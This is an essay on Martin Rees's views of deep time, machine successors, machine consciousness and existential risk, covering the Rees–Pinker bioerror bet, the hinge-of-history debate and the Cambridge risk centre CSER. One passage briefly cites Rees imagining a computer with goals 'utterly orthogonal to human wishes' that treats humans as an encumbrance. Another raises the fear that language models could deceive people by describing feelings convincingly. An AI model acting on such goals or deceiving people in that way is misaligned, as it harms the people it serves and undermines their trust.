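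Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

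Forecasts that move this much within a few months could move back. They also concern research and expert work, and a machine that outdoes every expert is still far from a culture that maintains itself and spreads through space. Even so, Erdil's median of 2040 is only 25 years after Rees's 2015 answer, which puts it near the early end of Rees's range and well short of the centuries he attributed to the cautious.

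As Rees says, decades and centuries are both less than a millionth of the time ahead, so exactly when machines overtake people hardly matters for the deep future. But it matters a good deal for his account of how that future begins. Nobody has yet set foot on Mars, so if machines overtake people in the next 15 years, the posthuman era will start in data centres on Earth, without any settlers on Mars having played a part.

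### Whether such a future would be good

Rees's view of a future dominated by machines depends largely on whether they are conscious. In the 2017 talk he asked whether consciousness emerges in any sufficiently complicated system or is special to "the wet hardware in our skulls", and he left the question open. In a passage of *On the Future* that Hanson quotes, he writes that the posthuman future would seem bleak if the machines are "zombies", philosophers' jargon for beings that behave as if they were conscious but experience nothing. If they do have experiences, he asks why people should not welcome their "future hegemony". In the article with Livio he no longer asks this, but writes that "we should surely welcome" it.

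The title of an August 2025 podcast interview, The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, goes further. The host, Daniel Faggella, asks his guests what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to the summary, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be squandering the chance of a "vastly more diverse and potent future", not losing our species. The host worded the title and summary, so they are weak evidence that Rees wants anybody to step aside. In *On the Future*, Rees wrote that he "certainly wouldn't wish for" such rapid changes in humanity here on Earth.

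It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious. Rees accepts that behaviour cannot prove consciousness. "I only know by analogy you're not a zombie," he said in 2017, and he thinks the same will be true of AI. In 2015 he argued that once robots observe and interpret the world as well as we do, we will have no more reason to dismiss them as zombies than to dismiss other people.

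But the analogy is much weaker for machines, because other people share our kind of brain, body and ancestry, while a robot may share only our behaviour. A language model learns from human writing about feelings, so it could describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any. Rees seems to see the problem. Premier Christian News reports that he said language models can string words together without any concept of what the words refer to, and that he fears outward behaviour will deceive people.

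One reply is that we shouldn't require certainty about whether machines are conscious, since nobody has it about other people either. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on its material, researchers could compare how machines and brains work. This is a reasonable hope, but it requires an accepted theory of consciousness, which doesn't exist yet.

People would lose little by waiting to hand the future to machines. A delay of ten thousand years would use up less than two millionths of the time the Sun has left, whereas a handover to machines without consciousness might permanently empty the future of everything that matters. Delay would do serious harm if conscious machines already existed and people mistreated them, and Rees asks whether we will have to worry about robots being underemployed or bored. That is a reason to treat such machines well, which people can do without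 putting them in charge.

Even if the machines are conscious, they could still be miserable or cruel. Pigs in factory farms are conscious, but that doesn't make their lives good. In the 2015 answer, Rees imagines a computer with goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes" that treats humans as an encumbrance, and consciousness would not make it kinder. In the debate Patel hosted, one of the main disagreements between Erdil and AI Futures forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was over how well future AIs will treat people. They also disagreed about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice".

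Perhaps Rees means consciousness as a minimum, and assumes that minds so much greater than ours would live well. In an interview excerpted by The Marginalian (2017), he hopes that our successors will understand the world better than we do. Understanding is worth having, but a mind could understand the world perfectly without enjoying any of it, and a diverse and potent future could still be full of suffering.

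Other people think humans are entitled to prefer humans, however good the machines are. Hanson says he may not be one of them, but he complains that Rees offers no arguments to the many who disagree with his view of machine hegemony. A reader commenting on the review argued that we are humans, we like humans, and we should keep machines too weak to crowd us out. The reader allowed a possible exception for uploaded human minds, because they are similar to us. Parents similarly put their own children first without believing those children are better than anyone else's.

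Darwin's line suggests the reply that our biological descendants will not keep our likeness either. If the creatures that watch the Sun die will be as different from us as we are from bacteria, it is hard to see why they should count as our kind when machines that grew out of human culture do not. Someone who cares most about human ideas might reasonably feel closer to the machines.

This is a good reply for the far future, but a much weaker one for the next few decades, when the people making way would be us and our children. We can accept that successors will eventually replace humanity and still refuse to be replaced now.

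## From the far future to the risks of this century

In 2003, eight years before the Edge essay, Rees was already using deep time as a reason to worry about the present. In an article for Times Higher Education just before *Our Final Hour* came out, he begins with the immense time ahead, much as he later would for Edge. He then adds a point missing from the Edge essay, that the next few generations could, through malice or accident, "jeopardise life's potential, foreclosing its human and posthuman future". This century therefore seems to him "the most crucial for Earth's history".

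Rees (2003), in *Our final hour*, compares us to the first animals that crawled onto land. If something had "clobbered" them, he writes, it would have jeopardized the evolution of all land animals. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because several groups of animals moved onto land independently, so killing one group might only have caused a delay. Humans may be harder to replace, because technological intelligence has evolved on Earth only once, as far as anyone knows. Animals have perhaps a billion years left, which might not be long enough for another species to evolve it.

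But most of the dangers in the article would not permanently end humanity's prospects. Rees imagines millions of people with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's mistake could kill everybody, but he says this situation is probably too unstable ever to arise, like a very high house of cards. Long before that, "a fanatic or weirdo" could cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and these might keep happening until society "corrodes and regresses". Some humans could survive such a collapse of civilisation. A thousand-year recovery would take up about a six-millionth of the time the Sun has left. Deep time makes a collapse much worse only if humanity never recovers, and Rees doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

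### Whether this century is special

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that we live at such an important time. In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" (2020), he roughly defines an influential time as one when resources spent directly on improving the long-term future do more good than at other times. He argues that if humanity lasts another million years, or 10,000 centuries, then before looking at any evidence we should give our century about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. If humanity lasts a billion years, the chance is 1 in 10 million. We would need extraordinary evidence to overcome these odds. MacAskill also argues that influence has tended to grow with knowledge. A well-meaning person in 1600 knew too little to improve the far future, and people in 2400 may think the same of us.

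The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied in "The Hinge of History Hypothesis" (2022) that MacAskill's definition is ambiguous in important ways and that neither argument succeeds. The first argument has much the same weakness as the doomsday argument. It treats our century as a random draw from all centuries, even though we know that ours is one of the first in which people might be able to kill everybody, and that everybody still lives on one planet. Extinction can also happen only once, so the early dangerous centuries carry more of the total risk. If every century from now on has a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out in the first but only a 0.06 percent chance of dying out in the fiftieth, because it probably won't last that long.

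MacAskill's point about knowledge seems better, but later people can use what they know only if they exist. His point is a good reason to save money and do research, but not to ignore an extinction risk we face now.

Rees's argument doesn't depend on this century being the most crucial, because reducing the danger now would be worthwhile even if the next ten centuries were all as dangerous as ours. He overstates his case more seriously at the end of the article, where he asks whether the cosmos will fill with complex life or stay empty and answers, "That choice will be made this century." Extinction this century would settle the matter, but survival until 2100 would not, since humanity could still destroy itself in 2150. He hopes that settlements beyond the Earth will make life secure, but a few dozen adventurers on Mars are unlikely to achieve that by 2100.

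### One part in a thousand

In his 2017 talk for Edge, Rees defended the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he co-founded at Cambridge, by arguing that the stakes are very high. He said that if the centre reduces the risk of a single catastrophe "by one part in 1000", it will have more than earned its keep. How much good that reduction would do depends on what he meant by "one part in 1000".

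If the catastrophe is human extinction, it would kill 8 billion people. Lowering its probability by 0.001, say from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would save 8 million lives in expectation. Lowering it by a thousandth of itself, from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, would save 80,000. But Rees said "catastrophe", which could mean something much smaller. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a 10 percent chance of happening, lowering that chance by a thousandth of itself would save 100 lives in expectation.

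Even that would probably be worth the money. When British officials decide whether to improve a road, they value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. At that rate, preventing 100 deaths is worth £200 million, even without counting people not yet born, and a small research centre costs far less.

Counting future people can make the figures much larger. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living for 80 years, 100 trillion people are still to come, and the same cut in risk from 1 percent to 0.999 percent saves a billion of them in expectation. But the philosopher David Thorstad points out in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023) that high risks in later centuries make it less valuable to survive this one. If a 1 percent risk of extinction returns every century, humanity can expect to last only about 10,000 more years, and the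 saving falls to 10 million. Rees's argument is therefore weaker the more danger he expects in later centuries, and it works best if the danger is high now and then falls.

The weak point in all these calculations is the figure of one part in a thousand for the change in risk. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of something that has never happened, and a centre that publicised dangerous ideas could even increase the risk.

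### The odds in *Our Final Hour*

In the book's most famous sentence, Rees puts the chance that "our present civilisation on Earth" will last until 2100 at no better than 50 percent. The estimate is about civilisation, but people have often read it as the chance of human extinction. The publishers encouraged this misreading. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, notes that the British edition, *Our Final Century*, lost the question mark in its original title and gained the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, quotes Rees's sentence correctly, but the headline still presents it as a prediction about human survival.

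An engineered virus could wreck a civilisation without coming close to causing human extinction. According to *Exaggerating the risks*, a critical series on estimates of extinction risk, the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. An engineered virus might be far worse than any natural one, but to cause extinction it would still have to reach every isolated community on Earth.

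The figure was Rees's judgement, rather than a calculation, of how likely we were to get through a range of dangers, including engineered viruses, laboratory accidents, nuclear war, runaway nanotechnology and physics experiments that might destroy the planet. He gave much the same odds in his 2010 talk. In the 2017 talk he predicted "a bumpy ride", a phrase he has used often since, but gave no number.

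Events so far have hardly tested Rees's estimate. If a 50 percent risk is spread evenly over the years from 2003 to 2100, it comes to about 0.7 percent a year, and civilisation would have had an 85 percent chance of reaching the end of 2026. Its survival so far therefore only slightly favours a forecast of no catastrophe over Rees's.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that estimates like Rees's are prophecy. He says the future of civilisation depends on knowledge nobody has created yet, so we can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. Deutsch thinks prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because we can see problems coming but not the solutions people will invent. That is true of known dangers, but people will also invent new ones, just as nobody in 1900 foresaw either penicillin or the hydrogen bomb. Governments also have to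 decide how much to spend on protection, and whatever they choose implies a rough probability of disaster.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complains instead that people reward pessimists for seeming serious and dismiss optimists as naive. He adds that doomsday predictions are easy to make and have all proved false. Those failures are better evidence against predictions of collapse than against predictions of human extinction, because only a collapse would leave survivors to notice that a prediction had come true.

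### The bet with Pinker

Rees made one prediction specific enough to test. On Long Bets, a website where people stake money on predictions and the winnings go to charity, he bet that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By bioerror he means an accident with the same effect as a biological attack. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, and the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) lists the stakes as $400.

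Pinker argued that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. The precedents he had in mind were small. An American cult made 751 people ill by poisoning restaurant food in 1984 but killed none, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. He also thought that very few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. His case was weaker on accidents. Many virologists think the flu pandemic of 1977, which killed perhaps 700,000 people, came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the strain was almost identical to one from the 1950s.

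Then Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties before the deadline. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker explain in their New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), that in January 2021 most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed at once to wait for clearer evidence, because they couldn't dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

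The evidence on COVID's origin is still in dispute. Many of the first known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals. In the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 scientists who advised the World Health Organization say most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. But the science writer Matt Ridley points out that the Wuhan institute was party to a plan to insert a feature called a furin cleavage site into a type of bat virus that had never been found with one. A virus of that type with such a site then appeared in the same city, and nobody has found the infected animals it might have come from.

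*Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (Weissman, 2026) combines several such clues and gets odds that strongly favour a research-related origin. But calculations like this depend heavily on how likely each clue would be under each explanation. In a 2024 debate on the question, with $100,000 at stake on each side, both judges decided for an animal origin. Carlson (2026) reports in *Animal spillover?* that the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries has since revived the argument.

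In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a way to settle the bet without resolving the scientific question. Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a lab leak was more likely than not. When Ridley checked that December, none had, and none is known to have done so in the remaining weeks, so Pinker won on the agreed terms. Pinker had told Ridley that he expected to win, even though he put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6. Rees also thought a lab leak was more likely than not.

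Covid is better evidence about another of Rees's predictions. In the 2017 talk he said that a pandemic in Britain or America would bring a real risk of social breakdown once hospitals were full, which might happen with only one person in 1,000 infected. In 2020 Covid overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy and New York, and society held together. It might not have if the disease had killed a tenth of the people it infected. Still, Covid suggests that civilisation is tougher than Rees thought, however the pandemic began.

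### The cathedral builders

Rees often asks why people who expected a shorter future planned further ahead than we do. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, he told the American Philosophical Society that medieval cathedral builders thought the world might end within a thousand years. They still began buildings that they would not live to see finished, while our plans span decades at most, even though we know the Earth has billions of years ahead.

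His explanation is that the builders' world changed slowly. They expected their grandchildren to live much as they did and share their faith, so they could be confident that a cathedral would still be wanted. We expect later generations to differ from us in ways we can't predict, and we do little because we aren't confident enough in any one picture of the future to commit to it.

This seems at least partly right, and it is a problem for the Edge essay. The builders planned ahead without knowing about deep time. If uncertainty is what stops us from planning, teaching people about deep time won't help much, and telling them that their successors may be machines could add to the uncertainty.

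The contrast is also less sharp than Rees makes it. The cathedrals people admire today are mostly the ones that somebody finished, and work on Cologne's stopped for about three centuries before its completion in 1880. Builders also didn't always have to wait for the benefits. Notre-Dame's clergy were using the choir within 20 years of the first stone, and donors believed their gifts would help their souls. Rees mentions a modern exception, the rules requiring radioactive waste stores to prevent leaks for at least 10,000 years. This exception fits his explanation well, because waste stays dangerous whatever our descendants are like, so planners can commit to containing it.

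Another reason plans are short-term is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 5 percent, £1 million of damage in 2100 counts as only about £27,000 today. Rees objects that this discriminates against people by their date of birth. Some children alive today will live into the 22nd century, and he wants governments to pay now to protect people in that century from the worst climate change, much as a householder pays for insurance.

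### From Cambridge to the House of Lords

CSER began with a conversation in a shared taxi in Copenhagen, when Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the philosopher Huw Price that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, and in 2012 he and Tallinn founded the centre with Rees. Rees brought scientific standing and a reputation for taking such dangers seriously. In 2017 he said the centre should use its "convening power" to bring leading biologists together and work out which fears are science fiction and which might come true.

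In one such exercise that year, 30 European and American experts picked out 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, and CSER researchers presented the results to the countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2018 the centre and several partners published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. The centre also helped set up a group in Parliament that speaks up for future generations. It is hard to show that any of this work made a catastrophe less likely.

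By 2026 CSER was an established part of the University of Cambridge. The university lists CSER, directed by Professor S. M. Amadae, as one of three centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. A job advertisement, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, mentions a master's degree in the subject and several recent appointments. The centre also works on a national project to give civil servants better access to research, according to *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

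Rees has pressed the same concerns in Parliament. He sat on the House of Lords committee that published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. At the time, the government's public register of national risks covered only the next two years. The committee recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. Ministers didn't create that office, though in 2022 they set up a resilience directorate and appointed a head of resilience.

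Almost all of this work would make sense even if the world were certain to end in 2150, because better vaccines, safer laboratories and stronger power grids protect people alive now and their children. In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Luke Kemp, then at CSER, and Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford argued that their field should rely less on the far future. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which treats the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the main thing at stake. They said this approach reflects the values of an unrepresentative few and could be used to justify dangerous measures. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of how valuable its long-term future would be.

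That separation makes sense for much of the research, but it can't settle every funding decision. Suppose one project would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 80 percent of humanity by 0.1 percentage points, and another would cut the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. The first would save an expected 6.4 million people alive today, and the second 4 million. Anyone who counts only the living should therefore fund the first, but those who expect the survivors' descendants to have a long and good future should probably fund the second.
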